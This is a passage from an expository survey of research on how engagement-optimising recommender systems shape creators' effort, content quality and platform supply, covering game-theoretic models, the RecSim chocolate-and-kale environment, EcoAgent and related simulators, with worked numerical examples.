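| Chronological | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All six are positive, and all but the last are statistically significant. They are also small, which Immorlica and colleagues think may be because readers score anger differently, with one giving a 3 where another gives a 2. They see the stronger results for political tweets as support for the theory, since anger should be a more effective trick in politics.

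Using favourites to measure quality is a serious weakness. Favourites are a form of engagement, and in the model both quality and tricks raise engagement. Even if every tweet were equally good, angry ones would collect more favourites as long as anger attracts attention. The test would then find a positive correlation even though gaming and quality were unrelated. Favourites also depend on how many followers an author has and how widely the ranker has already shown the tweet.

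Many of the other emotions in the survey, including positive ones, also correlated positively with favourites. This suggests that emotional tweets are simply more popular, since the theory doesn't predict that happy tweets need extra quality to compensate. In the personalised feed, the correlation is also higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets separately. That would happen if political tweets were both angrier and more popular than others, even if anger and popularity were unrelated within each group.

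The data are therefore compatible with the theory, but they would look much the same if the theory were wrong. A better test would measure quality independently of the audience's reactions, for example with expert ratings of accuracy or records of the hours spent on each item.

### When users differ in tolerance

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are identical, ranking by engagement always yields at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. In the worked example, engagement is 2.33 under engagement ranking and 0.67 under quality ranking. This advantage can disappear when users differ.

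Suppose two creators compete for users, half of whom have almost no tolerance for tricks and half of whom have a tolerance of 0.5. Tricks take no effort, and α = 1. An item with enough tricks to win over the tolerant users drives the others away, so each creator has to choose which group to target. In the equilibrium that Immorlica and colleagues derive for two types of user, each creator in this example targets each group half the time.

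An item for the intolerant group has almost no tricks and a quality between 0 and 0.5. An item for the tolerant group has a quality between 0 and 0.25 and at least half a unit of tricks. Creators invest no more than this because each is competing mainly for half the audience. In a quarter of cases, both creators aim at tolerant users, so an intolerant user who arrives finds nothing acceptable and leaves.

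Across the possible pairs of items, ranking by engagement gives an average consumed quality of about 0.20 and engagement of about 0.41. Ranking by quality would raise both to 0.67, because creators would drop the tricks and compete for all users.

More generally, with N types of user whose tolerances are far enough apart, consumed quality under engagement ranking can be as low as 1/N even though tricks take no effort, while quality ranking keeps it at 2/3. For a large enough N, engagement ranking can also produce less engagement than quality ranking, and numerical estimates suggest that this can happen for any N from two upwards. The proof uses tolerances that are far enough apart to split the audience but low enough that creators can't get much engagement from tricks alone. Very tolerant users would provide plenty of engagement without any quality, so this loss of engagement is possible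 but should not be expected on every platform.

A platform could easily miss this loss because it appears only after creators adapt. For any fixed set of items, ranking by engagement always produces the most engagement.

Quality is hard to observe, so Immorlica and colleagues suggest ranking content by a noisy estimate of quality, based on occasional user feedback. This might be worth trying even for a company that cares only about engagement.

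### When random recommendation does better

In the linear model with identical users and α above zero, engagement ranking always gives users less utility than random recommendation. Creators make no effort under random recommendation, and users keep the whole baseline utility. When ranked by engagement, creators compete by adding tricks until most or all of that baseline is gone. If α is zero or negative, there is no baseline to lose, and users get no utility under either rule.

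"Random" is a stronger benchmark than the name suggests, because the ranker still removes everything the user would refuse. The comparison also depends on effortless content having some value. That may be true of holiday photographs posted for friends, but few people would get much from a repair video made without any effort. Judged by quality alone, random recommendation is the worst rule in the table.

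*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) studies rankers that order items by quality and show the item at each rank with a fixed probability, which never increases further down the list. These rankers range from always showing the best item to choosing at random. If two creators face the linear costs used here, average consumed quality is 0.67 when the ranker always shows the better item and 0.29 when it does so three quarters of the time. Quality falls because randomness reduces the reward for making the better item, so creators put less effort into quality.

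When users vary, engagement ranking can beat random recommendation. Immorlica and colleagues show this for a version of the game based on watch time, in which a user's utility is multiplied by τ, so more tolerant users also get more out of quality. If the tolerant group in the two-group example has a tolerance of only 0.1, the groups are so similar that creators rarely gain by aiming at the tolerant one alone. They aim at the intolerant group 90% of the time, with items of quality up to 0.95 and almost no tricks.

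Tolerant users benefit from this. They would have put up with some tricks, but they mostly see good items that creators made for less tolerant users. Average welfare under engagement ranking is about 0.079, compared with 0.05 under random recommendation. If the tolerant group's tolerance is 0.5, the audience splits as before, and average welfare is lower under engagement ranking (0.083) than under random recommendation (0.25).

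The first result depends on the multiplication by τ. Removing it does not change which items a user accepts, so creators behave the same, but welfare in the case with similar groups is then about 0.79 under engagement ranking and 1 under random recommendation. Intolerant users gain nothing from engagement ranking in either version, and multiplying by their near-zero tolerance makes their loss count for almost nothing. So whether engagement ranking beats random recommendation here depends on how one compares one user's benefit with another's loss, which no experiment on the ranker could settle.

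### Creators who benefit from each other's effort

In the game so far, one creator's work affects another only by competing with it. With language models, it can also improve a rival's content without extra effort from the rival, because a model may train on a careful article or look it up while helping the rival write. Economists call such a benefit a spillover. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies how spillovers affect creators' incentive to make an effort.

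Each creator in their model chooses an effort between 0 and 1 and pays for it, but the quality of each item depends on everyone's effort. Other people's effort never lowers the quality of a creator's own work, and never makes the creator's own effort less productive. In one version, based on a network of who benefits from whom, the quality of creator i's item is

Qᵢ = xᵢ(qᵢ + Σⱼ qᵢⱼxⱼ)

where xᵢ is the creator's effort, qᵢ is what that effort produces unaided, and qᵢⱼ is how much creator i gains from creator j. The platform observes quality but not effort, and divides users' attention accordingly.

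Ohayon and colleagues show that two common ways of dividing attention can leave creators without a stable outcome. One is to divide it in proportion to quality. In their example, the first creator's quality is 0.5x₁ and the second's is x₁x₂, so the second depends entirely on the first. Effort costs each of them 0.25 per unit. The first creator's share of attention works out as

0.5x₁ / (0.5x₁ + x₁x₂) = 1 / (1 + 2x₂)

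which does not depend on x₁ at all. Working harder improves both items by the same proportion, so the first creator pays for an improvement that wins no extra attention, and would do better to cut back. If the first creator stops completely, the second creator's effort produces nothing, and the second stops too. But then the slightest effort would win the first creator the whole audience, the second would respond with an effort of about 0.91, and the first would start to cut back again.

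Free-riding in this model differs slightly from copying, because a creator who makes no effort has no quality, however hard everybody else works. Quality falls because the creator whose work others use stops investing when the benefit goes equally to a competitor. It might fall further if borrowed material could replace a creator's own effort, but the model's assumptions rule that out.

The other method is to give all the attention to the best item, as in the game of Immorlica and colleagues. Ohayon and colleagues give an example in which this method is unstable even without spillovers. The weaker creator gives up, the stronger one then reduces its effort, and the weaker one has a reason to return. Their proof concerns pure equilibria, in which nobody chooses at random. The worked game earlier in this section also has no pure equilibrium, but it has a mixed one with a definite average quality.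 Without a pure equilibrium, behaviour may keep shifting, but quality does not necessarily collapse.

Ohayon and colleagues propose to stop creators from competing for the same attention. The platform reserves a share pᵢ of attention for each creator and grants a fraction of it equal to the item's quality Qᵢ, so the creator receives pᵢQᵢ. A rival's success no longer reduces what a creator receives, and spillovers then encourage effort, because good work by others makes a creator's own effort more productive. They prove that this scheme always has a pure equilibrium, and that one such equilibrium is at least as good as any other for every creator and for total quality.

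Reserving 0.6 of attention for the first creator in the example and 0.4 for the second is enough to make both work at full effort. Their qualities are then 0.5 and 1, and they receive 0.3 and 0.4 of the attention. The platform has to fill the remaining 0.3 with something else, and Ohayon and colleagues suggest baseline or AI-generated material. Their measure of welfare adds up the quality of everything creators make, so it does not count what users lose by seeing filler.

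Choosing the best shares of attention is also hard. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can come close to the optimum in every case. On large random networks, a simple method does nearly as well as the best possible one. It looks for the largest group of easily motivated creators that the platform has enough attention to motivate, and gives each just enough to make the effort worthwhile.

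The remedy requires a platform that can measure quality and reward it directly. Creators in this model cannot use gaming tricks. If the platform rewarded engagement instead of quality, a reserved share would still protect creators from their rivals, but they could again use clickbait titles to increase their share with little effort.

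## How quality and supply decline over many rounds

Creators in the games described so far choose only once. On a working platform they publish repeatedly, and each upload affects how many people see the next one. Supply can worsen because creators reduce their effort, leave, or have their good items crowded out by easily made new content.

### Slow learning

Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study a ranker that has to learn who makes good content. One user arrives in each round, and the ranker picks a creator before it has any feedback on what that creator has just made, so effort can benefit a creator only in later rounds. The chosen creator receives a payoff of 1. A creator's effort e immediately lowers that creator's payoff by eᶜ, whether or not the ranker picks them, and the exponent c (at least 1) determines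 how steeply this loss rises with effort. Creators discount the future, so a payoff one round away counts for β times as much as the same payoff today, with β between 0 and 1.

The ranker uses Hedge, a standard learning algorithm. Hedge adds up the utility that each creator's past content would have given the current user, and picks each creator with a probability proportional to

exp(ηₜ × the creator's total)

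The learning rate ηₜ determines how much a better record improves a creator's chances. Designers often let it shrink as 1/√t, where t is the round number, because in the long run the ranker does almost as well as the best fixed rule for assigning users to creators. A shrinking rate also weakens the reward for effort. Suppose two creators have equal totals and one adds an extra unit of utility. At the learning rate of round 100, this raises that creator's chance from 50% to about 52.5%. By round 10,000, the chance rises only to about 50.25%, although the extra unit takes as much effort as before.

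Hu and colleagues prove an upper bound on effort that holds in every equilibrium. If the final round is far away and we ignore the small share of picks that the ranker makes at random, the bound is

effort in round t ≤ (ηₜ₊₁ × β/(1 − β))^(1/(c − 1))

The proof is in the full version of the paper, which Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title. It compares a creator's plan with an otherwise identical plan that has no effort in round t. Dropping the effort e saves eᶜ. It also lowers the creator's chance in each later round by at most ηₜ₊₁ × e, and all later rounds together are worth β/(1 − β) at today's value. In equilibrium the saving cannot exceed the loss, so

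eᶜ ≤ ηₜ₊₁ × β/(1 − β) × e

Dividing both sides by e leaves e to the power c − 1, which gives the exponent in the bound.

With quadratic cost (c = 2) and a learning rate of 1/√t, the bound takes these values:

| Round | Upper bound on effort, β = 0.9 | Upper bound on effort, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009 | 0.099 |

The bound tends to zero, so effort must too. The bound is only an upper limit, so actual effort in a given round may be much lower. For two creators with equal records and β = 0.9, extra effort stops raising a creator's net benefit once effort reaches about 0.11 in round 100, an eighth of the bound.

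The second column shows how much a creator's effort can depend on patience. A creator with β = 0.99 may still be making a substantial effort after 10,000 rounds. If a round lasts a day, β = 0.9 means a payoff next week is worth less than half as much as one today, which seems too impatient for someone building a channel. The shape of the cost also matters. With β = 0.9, the bound in round 10,000 is 0.3 under cubic cost instead of 0.09, while under linear cost effort must stop altogether from round 81.

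The ranker's reward is already the user's true utility, and creators have no gaming tricks available, so this decline is not a case of Goodhart's law. A better metric would not help, because the problem is that the ranker responds to its reward too slowly. Users are also worse off as quality falls, since in this model a user's utility can never exceed the creator's effort.

Hedge also requires information on the quality of every creator's content, including content the ranker did not show. A real ranker gets feedback only on what it shows. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for EXP3, which needs only this limited feedback, but the bound is much looser. With two creators, quadratic cost and β = 0.9, it is about 2.3 in round 10,000 and falls below 1 only after some 290,000 rounds. Effort still tends to zero, but the bound does not rule out a very slow decline.

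Hu and colleagues doubt that real platforms use these exact algorithms, but expect the lesson about slow learning to apply more widely. The disappearance of effort depends on the learning rate approaching zero. If the rate stayed at 0.1, the Hedge bound in the example would stay at 0.9. Raising the rate could leave creators with no equilibrium in which they all make the same fixed choices, so Hu and colleagues instead propose rankers that punish low effort. The creators in their model plan every round in advance, so they cannot respond to a lucky start or a sudden loss of viewers.

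### Creators who leave

A creator with too small an audience may stop publishing. Models of this process usually assume that creators need a certain amount of exposure or engagement over some period to keep publishing, according to the survey *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024).

*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives each creator a threshold of this kind, and a creator who falls below it leaves for good. The paper compares a ranker that always gives each user the best available match with one that plans which creators to keep.

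One of their examples has six users and three creators, each of whom needs two viewers per period. Creator 1 is the best match for users 1, 2 and 3, creator 2 for users 4 and 5, and creator 3 for user 6 alone. Users 3 and 5 each have a second choice that is almost as good as their first. If the difference is 0.1, the rewards are as follows:

| | Best match, first period | Best match, later periods | Planned matching, every period |
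|---|---|---|---|
| Users 1, 2 and 4, each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Users 3 and 5, each | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| User 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |

Under best-match ranking, creator 3 has only one viewer and leaves, and user 6 then gets nothing of value. The planning ranker sends user 5 to creator 3. That would leave creator 2 one viewer short, so the ranker also sends user 3 to creator 2. Users 3 and 5 lose 0.1 each, and everyone else keeps their favourite creator. A platform that measured only the first period would wrongly choose best-match ranking.

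Mladenov and colleagues then simulated larger platforms with 50 creators. In the first two settings below, about 4,500 users each saw one creator per period, and a creator needed 80 views to stay. In the third, about 900 users each saw four creators at a time, and the threshold was 9. The figures are averages over repeated runs.

| Setting | Creators left, best match | Creators left, planned matching |
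|---|---|---|
| Topics equally popular | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Some topics much more popular | 34.4 | 42.0 |
| Unequal popularity, four creators shown at a time | 11.8 | 34.2 |

In the third setting, planning also raised average user welfare by about 31%. If users cared much less about the later recommendations in each set, 47.2 creators survived, because the ranker could give those places to struggling creators with little loss to users. Planned matching also kept more creators in simulations based on film ratings and on Twitter follower data.

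Users in these runs lose out because the creators who would have suited them best have left. No creator's work gets worse, and the harm again does not come from a faulty metric, because best-match ranking maximises what users actually gain at the time.

In these simulations, the ranker is given every user's tastes, every creator's topic and every threshold, so the results show what planning could achieve under favourable conditions. Mladenov and colleagues also tested randomness as an alternative to planning, using a ranker that chose creators at random, with better matches more likely, but it did worse than best-match ranking.

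A real platform would have to find out which creators are worth keeping before they leave. Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023), in *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, study a ranker that starts without this information and must show each creator a minimum number of times per period, such as a month, or lose them. They give algorithms whose average loss per round, compared with a ranker that had full information from the start, shrinks towards zero in the long run. Losses may be considerable before then, while the ranker is still learning.

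Guaranteeing every creator some exposure would be simpler but wasteful. In an example from De Pasquale and colleagues, one creator has broad appeal, one serves a niche, and one makes low-quality content that nobody prefers. Creators are likely to leave if their share of exposure falls below 10%. A ranker that maximises immediate utility gives the niche creator about 5% and the low-quality creator nothing, so both will probably leave. Guaranteeing all three a minimum share keeps the niche creator on the platform but forces the ranker to show the low-quality content. Creators leaving can therefore raise or lower average quality, depending on who leaves.

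Operators may also decide that some creators are not worth supporting. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) shows that, in its model, a platform maximises revenue by giving traffic to the most valuable creator first. The platform supports the less valuable creator only if that creator exceeds a minimum capability, and even then it stops their following from reaching its natural size. Because the platform judges creators by expected revenue, it could deny support to a good creator whose audience rarely pays.

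*Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues, 2024) models users leaving as well. Each user sees a fixed number of creators per period and leaves if even one of them is a poor enough match. Losing one creator can then drive away users whom other creators needed, and those creators leave too. The paper cites research on the streaming site Twitch, where the departure of a star led smaller creators of similar content to reduce their effort.

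In the worst case, always giving users their favourites can provably leave a platform with none of the long-term engagement that planning would have preserved. Suppose two users have different favourite creators, but either creator would satisfy both users, and each creator needs two viewers to stay. If the ranker gives both users their favourite, each creator has one viewer and leaves, and the platform ends up empty. If it sends both users to the same creator, both users and that creator stay. The proof shows that such collapses are possible, not that they are common. Planning is also harder when users can leave. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable engagement in every case.

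### When users are more satisfied and creators make less

Better matching can also reduce output among creators who stay. In Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, each creator has a fixed topic and a fixed quality, and chooses only how much to produce. The platform divides each user's attention among creators in proportion to

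amount produced × exp(b × relevance to the user)

The number b measures how precise the matching is. At b = 0 the platform ignores relevance, and when b is high almost all attention goes to the closest match. Creators want attention but have to pay for what they produce.

Consider an illustrative case with identical users and two creators, one with a relevance of 1 and the other with a relevance of 0. Each item costs its creator 5% of the total attention available. The equilibrium changes with b as follows:

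| Matching precision, b | Average relevance of what users see | Items produced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.7 |

When the platform ignores relevance, a creator can win attention only by producing more than its rival, so both produce a lot. When matching is precise, the more relevant creator gets nearly all the attention while producing very little, and the other has little chance of winning any, however much it produces.

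Yao and colleagues prove that this happens generally when users are identical and creators differ in relevance. User satisfaction, which they define as the average relevance of what users see, always rises with b. Total production can also rise at first, but it falls once b passes a certain level. If each item cost the more relevant creator in the example twice as much, production would grow from 6.7 items at b = 0 to 7.5 at about b = 0.7, because better matching would offset that creator's higher costs and make the contest more even.

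The theorem compares equilibria at different settings and does not model how a platform changes over time. If a platform kept refining its matching, supply would decline, but the decline would not show up in its satisfaction figures. Average relevance stays the same if every creator produces half as much, although users who return every day would run out of new material sooner.

Yao and colleagues also simulated 200 creators and 1,000 users with varied tastes, and found the same trade-off there and in a version built from film ratings. They then searched for the settings that maximised satisfaction plus half of total production. Starting from almost exact matching, the search improved this score by more than 20%, mostly by giving more varied recommendations to users with broad tastes. The improvement depends on the weight given to production, which a platform would have to choose.

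The model holds quality fixed, so lower production does not imply lower quality. Creators make ten items at b = 0 partly because they are racing to post more, and Yao and colleagues regard both extremes as undesirable. In the game of Immorlica and colleagues, random recommendation removed all reason for effort because each creator made just one item. In Yao and colleagues' model, random recommendation encourages creators to make many items, but the model cannot show whether those items would also be worse.

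### Cheap content and the limits of trial audiences

Supply can also deteriorate while the number of items grows. In Zou and Xu's toy model, new items must do well with small trial audiences to reach larger ones. The three trial audiences start at 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers per item. The total number of trial views at each stage is fixed, so if uploads triple, each item gets a third as many viewers and chance has more influence on its result.

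The trials still work when the number of items triples, provided the added items are ordinary mediocre ones. The share of good items at the top falls to about 7% only when producers design the added items to do just enough to pass the test, for example with a striking cover and a strong first three seconds.

The 7% figure depends on three strong assumptions: the number of good items stays the same, every added item is tuned to the test, and the platform does not change the test in response. The calculation compares different amounts of content and does not model change over time.

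Mediocre content can overwhelm the trials even if nobody tunes it, but only in much larger volumes. When uploads reach ten times their original number, about 12% of the items at the top are good, and at a hundred times only about 0.1% are. If good content also grows a hundredfold, good items still make up only about 10% of the top, because each item has so few trial viewers that the platform can barely tell good from bad.

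A platform could keep the trials accurate by showing each item to as many viewers as before. But if untested items originally took up 10% of users' time, a tenfold increase in uploads would raise that to 100%.

Accurate trials can also fail when good items are rare enough. Zou and Xu give the example of a trial that passes 90% of good items and 10% of mediocre ones. If 5% of uploads are good, about 30% of those that pass are good. If only 0.05% of uploads are good, the figure falls below 0.5%.

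The point at which selection fails is uncertain. Zou and Xu halved and doubled each parameter in turn, and the inflow needed to push good items below half of the top audience ranged from about three to forty times the original. When they doubled three parameters in the platform's favour at once, the inflow needed rose to between fifty and nearly two hundred times the original. More content always meant a smaller share of good items at the top, but the model cannot predict when a real platform would reach a given share.

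Inflow can also push creators out by reducing their pay. Zou and Xu describe TikTok's $200 million fund for American creators, which was set up in 2020 and divided according to views. As more creators joined, pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views, according to one well-known creator. A creator who needs a certain income to continue could then have to stop even if their audience had not shrunk. In Zou and Xu's interactive demonstration, creators and users can leave, and users and advertising revenue decline once uploads exceed three to five times their original level. Zou and Xu invented the rules for these departures, so the demonstration illustrates how inflow and exit could reinforce each other but is not evidence that they do.

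## Ranking agents trained by reinforcement learning on simulated platforms

In the simulations of the previous section, best-match ranking lost creators because it maximised only each user's immediate gain. A ranker trained by reinforcement learning can take later effects into account because it learns from all the reward that follows its choices. When that reward is engagement, the effect on quality depends on how far ahead the ranker plans and on whether creators respond.

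### State, action and reward

For a ranker, the state is everything about the user that affects what happens next, such as interests and satisfaction with the platform. The ranker has to infer much of this from past behaviour. The action is what it shows, and the reward is usually clicks or viewing time. Training searches for a policy that maximises

r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the next item, r₂ the reward from the one after that, and so on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets the planning horizon. At δ = 0 only the next item counts. A reward ten items later counts for 35% of its value at δ = 0.9 and for 90% at δ = 0.99.

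The click on an alarming title counts in the first term of this sum. If the title also makes the user slightly less willing to click in future, the loss is spread in small amounts over many later terms, and a low δ shrinks those terms to almost nothing. A ranker with a short horizon therefore favours items that increase engagement now but reduce it later, even if their total effect on engagement is negative.

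Platform logs are poor data for training a ranker to plan ahead, because they record how users responded to the old ranker, not how they would have responded to a different one. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a Google toolkit for building simulated users to train on instead. In one of its environments, users can see an item's topic before they choose it but learn its quality only afterwards. This is closer to real clickbait than the game of Immorlica and colleagues, in which users judge every item perfectly in advance.

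### Chocolate and kale

RecSim's best-known environment for long-term satisfaction has two extremes of content. "Chocolate" produces a lot of immediate engagement but gradually lowers the user's satisfaction, while "kale" produces less engagement and raises satisfaction. The model comes from *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019), which gives manipulative and provocative material as examples of chocolate.

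A number p records the user's recent diet. With the settings of the paper's first experiment, each item changes it as follows:

after kale: p becomes 0.9p + 1

after chocolate: p becomes 0.9p − 1

The factor 0.9 means that users gradually forget what they saw earlier. Satisfaction s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on p:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25p))

Average engagement is 8s for a chocolate item and 2s for a kale item.

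Suppose a user starts at p = 0, so satisfaction is 0.5. The first item brings 4 units of engagement if it is chocolate and 1 if it is kale. One chocolate item lowers p to −1 and satisfaction to 0.44, so a second brings 3.50. One kale item raises p to 1 and satisfaction to 0.56, so a second brings 1.12. Continuing the calculation without random noise gives these values:

| Item | Engagement, always chocolate | Engagement, always kale | Running total, chocolate | Running total, kale |
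|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 1.12 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 1.41 | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| 9 | 1.55 | 1.61 | 22.9 | 12.3 |
| 15 | 1.02 | 1.75 | 30.1 | 22.5 |
| 24 | 0.74 | 1.81 | 37.6 | 38.6 |

Kale brings more engagement per item than chocolate from the ninth item onwards, but its total overtakes chocolate's only at the 24th. Someone who stopped a test after 20 items would therefore pick the wrong policy.

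A ranker with δ = 0 always shows chocolate, because a chocolate item brings four times as much immediate engagement as a kale item at any level of satisfaction. After 23 chocolate items, the user is so dissatisfied that engagement has collapsed. Another chocolate item would bring only 0.74, but a kale item would bring 0.19, so chocolate is still the best choice for the next item.

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the discounted total is 20.7 for constant chocolate and 14.8 for constant kale. With δ = 0.95, it is 30.3 for chocolate and 32.4 for kale. The ranking of the two policies reverses at a δ of about 0.94, even though the users, content and metric stay the same.

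RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial, builds a version with a continuous scale. Each item has a "kaleness" k from 0 (pure chocolate) to 1 (pure kale), and consuming it adds 2(k − ½) to the discounted value of p, plus some noise. Engagement is a random viewing time whose logarithm has an average of

s × (k × the kale level + (1 − k) × the chocolate level)

The ranker shows three items, and the user picks one with a probability proportional to e^(1 − k). The user is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to pick pure chocolate as pure kale. Even if the ranker included kale in every list, the user would often choose something else.

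### Why the later cost is hard to learn

The calculation above uses the model's exact rules, but a learning ranker has to estimate each action's long-run value from experience. In this environment, those values differ only slightly. One recommendation moves p by a single unit, and that effect fades by a tenth with each further item, while the difference in immediate engagement is large and obvious.

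Mladenov and colleagues trained rankers with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. When they added noise to the satisfaction signal the ranker received, its estimates for chocolate and kale became almost indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels, and the resulting policies were very poor. A ranker can therefore be trained to maximise a long-term objective and still fail to learn about later harm.

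Their main remedy is to make the ranker repeat each choice several times before it can change. Five kale items in a row have a larger effect than one, so the difference in value is easier to detect. They tried runs of three and five, and the better policies collected up to almost twice as much reward when δ was 0.99. A penalty for switching between the two kinds of content gave smaller gains, and too high a penalty made the ranker perform worse than it did with none.

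They chose this slow-moving model because field experiments had found that changes in the quality and number of advertisements altered users' willingness to click over months. They estimate that the relevant horizon on a large platform could be 10,000 to 100,000 interactions, compared with 24 items in the worked example.

A ranker can also raise engagement by changing what users like. Mladenov and colleagues count the ability to create new interests among the main promises of reinforcement learning for recommendation. Ie and colleagues describe another RecSim environment in which users may start out interested in low-quality topics, but their interests shift with exposure. A ranker that plans ahead can move them towards better topics and increase overall engagement, because good items there use up less of a user's time budget and so sessions last longer. If poor items prolonged sessions,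 the same reward would favour moving users towards low-quality topics. The reward does not account for whether users would have wanted the change, and afterwards they may engage happily with content they once had no interest in.

### Creators who respond to the ranker

RecSim's original environments draw items from a fixed distribution, so recommendations don't affect what creators make next. In *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021) extended RecSim with creators who react to recommendations, and trained a ranker called EcoAgent to account for those creators.

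Each simulated platform has 50 users and 10 creators, who start with 20 items each across 10 topics. Users' enjoyment depends on an item's topic and on its quality, which the ranker cannot observe. A creator's satisfaction rises with recommendations and favourable responses and falls without them. Creators make more items when their satisfaction is rising and leave if it falls below a threshold. All creators shift towards topics users have liked.

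EcoAgent's reward combines both sides:

(1 − w) × user's utility + w × (creator's utility if shown − creator's utility if not shown)

The provider weight w sets how much creators count relative to users, from 0 (users only) to 1 (creators only). Adding up the effect of each recommendation on every creator would be impractical on a large platform. Zhan and colleagues prove that it is enough to compare the recommended creator's outcomes with and without the recommendation, provided that creators who miss out are not affected by who was recommended instead. The ranker observes only one of these two outcomes, so it uses a neural network trained on creators' histories to predict both.

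The researchers trained the EcoAgent ranker with δ = 0.99 and tested each version on 50 new platforms for 20 steps. In the main setting, a creator's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of accumulated feedback. Going from 1 unit of feedback to 2 adds 0.69 to satisfaction, while going from 10 to 11 adds only 0.10, so EcoAgent gains most by helping creators with small audiences. More creators stayed on the platform when the provider weight w was high than when the ranker considered users alone. Weights up to 0.6 raised creators' satisfaction with little loss to users, and some settings also left users better off. Weights close to 1 noticeably reduced users' reward, though it stayed above what random recommendation achieved.

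The result depends on creator satisfaction rising logarithmically. When satisfaction instead rose linearly at the same rate for every creator, the provider weight made little difference, because a recommendation added as much to the satisfaction of a popular creator as to that of one about to leave.

Zhan and colleagues then made one group of creators more responsive than the other. EcoAgent raised the creators' total satisfaction by favouring that group, but fewer creators survived than under the ranker that considered only users. The reward was an incomplete metric, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, because it measured creators' total utility but not whether enough of them stayed to keep the platform healthy. Zhan and colleagues suggest rewarding the change in a creator's probability of staying instead.

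In EcoAgent, simulated creators adjust their topics and how much they produce, but each draws the quality of new items from a fixed distribution. Average quality can therefore change only when some creators leave or produce more than others. The experiments provide evidence about keeping creators on a platform, but they cannot show whether a learning ranker would push a good creator into making clickbait.

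### Carvalho's toy society

A ranker rewarded for activity can also gain from recommendations that fail. The master's thesis *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2021) demonstrates this with a network of people who repeatedly play a game with their neighbours. Each person either cooperates or defects. In the main version, a defector paired with a cooperator receives 2 and the cooperator loses 1, while two cooperators receive 1 each. People tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. They also try to replace links to defectors, and the recommender chooses the new contact.

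Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise the final number of cooperators (the aligned goal) and others to maximise how often people replaced a link (the measure of engagement). These goals conflict because people have no reason to replace a link to a cooperator, but someone given another defector will soon want to try again. In networks of 500 people, simple rules that recommended cooperators produced more cooperation and fewer replacements, and rules that recommended defectors had the opposite effect.

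The trained engagement maximisers usually left the society worse off than the aligned recommenders did. The trade-off among the simple rules was also only rough, so a high number of replacements did not guarantee low cooperation.

The model contains no articles or videos, but cooperation resembles quality in one respect, because the person who provides it gives something up and somebody else benefits. Unlike EcoAgent's creators, the people in Carvalho's model can stop cooperating when it is no longer worthwhile. But they stop by imitating others, and a professional creator who studies view counts may respond quite differently.

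Carvalho also let people choose between recommenders. Competition generally made the society better off than it was with an engagement maximiser alone or with no recommender. The aligned recommender could take over even when most of the population started with engagement maximisers. People in this model feel a bad recommendation directly in their payoffs, whereas users of a real platform may find it harder to tell which ranker has served them well.

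### Newer simulators

These experiments date from 2019 to 2021, and later simulators model more of the platform around the ranker. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) presents SMORES, a RecSim-inspired simulator that includes creators and several competing recommenders. Consumers choose one recommender, receive a list from it and pick an item. They reconsider their choice of recommender only periodically, so competition is slower than if they compared recommenders at every visit.

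Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a much more detailed model in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*. Their digital twin, a virtual copy of a system that preserves its feedback, has separate modules for users, content, interactions and the platform. A small group of creators makes most of the videos. Each user has a preference profile of 50 numbers, which drifts as they watch, and memories that fade unless refreshed. Language models can write personas and captions, plan creators' campaigns and predict trends.

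In each simulated viewing, the user swipes away almost at once if the video's hook is too weak. Otherwise, how well the video matches the user affects how much of it they watch, which in turn affects the chance of a like, comment or share. The content module stores hook strength and watch quality separately, so a researcher could follow a video with a strong opening and little else, a kind of video that the single chocolate-to-kale scale cannot represent.

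Researchers can swap the platform's rules for recommendation, promotion and moderation separately to test one change at a time. The digital twin draws a new video's quality from its category and its creator's characteristics, so any result about declining quality would depend on how exposure affects those characteristics. The extra detail also brings many more assumptions that researchers have to check against real behaviour.

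More realistic simulation has not always come with a better reward. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) combines a language model that selects varied categories with a reinforcement learner that selects items within them. The system is trained and tested on simulated users derived from a short-video platform's logs. The paper measures long-term satisfaction as the sum of a user's clicks or ratings over a session. When clicks are the signal, this is engagement over a longer period, and the simulator has no creators who could respond to that engagement.

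### Whether a longer horizon is enough

Making the ranker plan further ahead is a natural response to the chocolate problem, and the worked example supports it up to a point. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 makes constant kale beat constant chocolate, and a company that wants engagement next year has a commercial reason to make the change.

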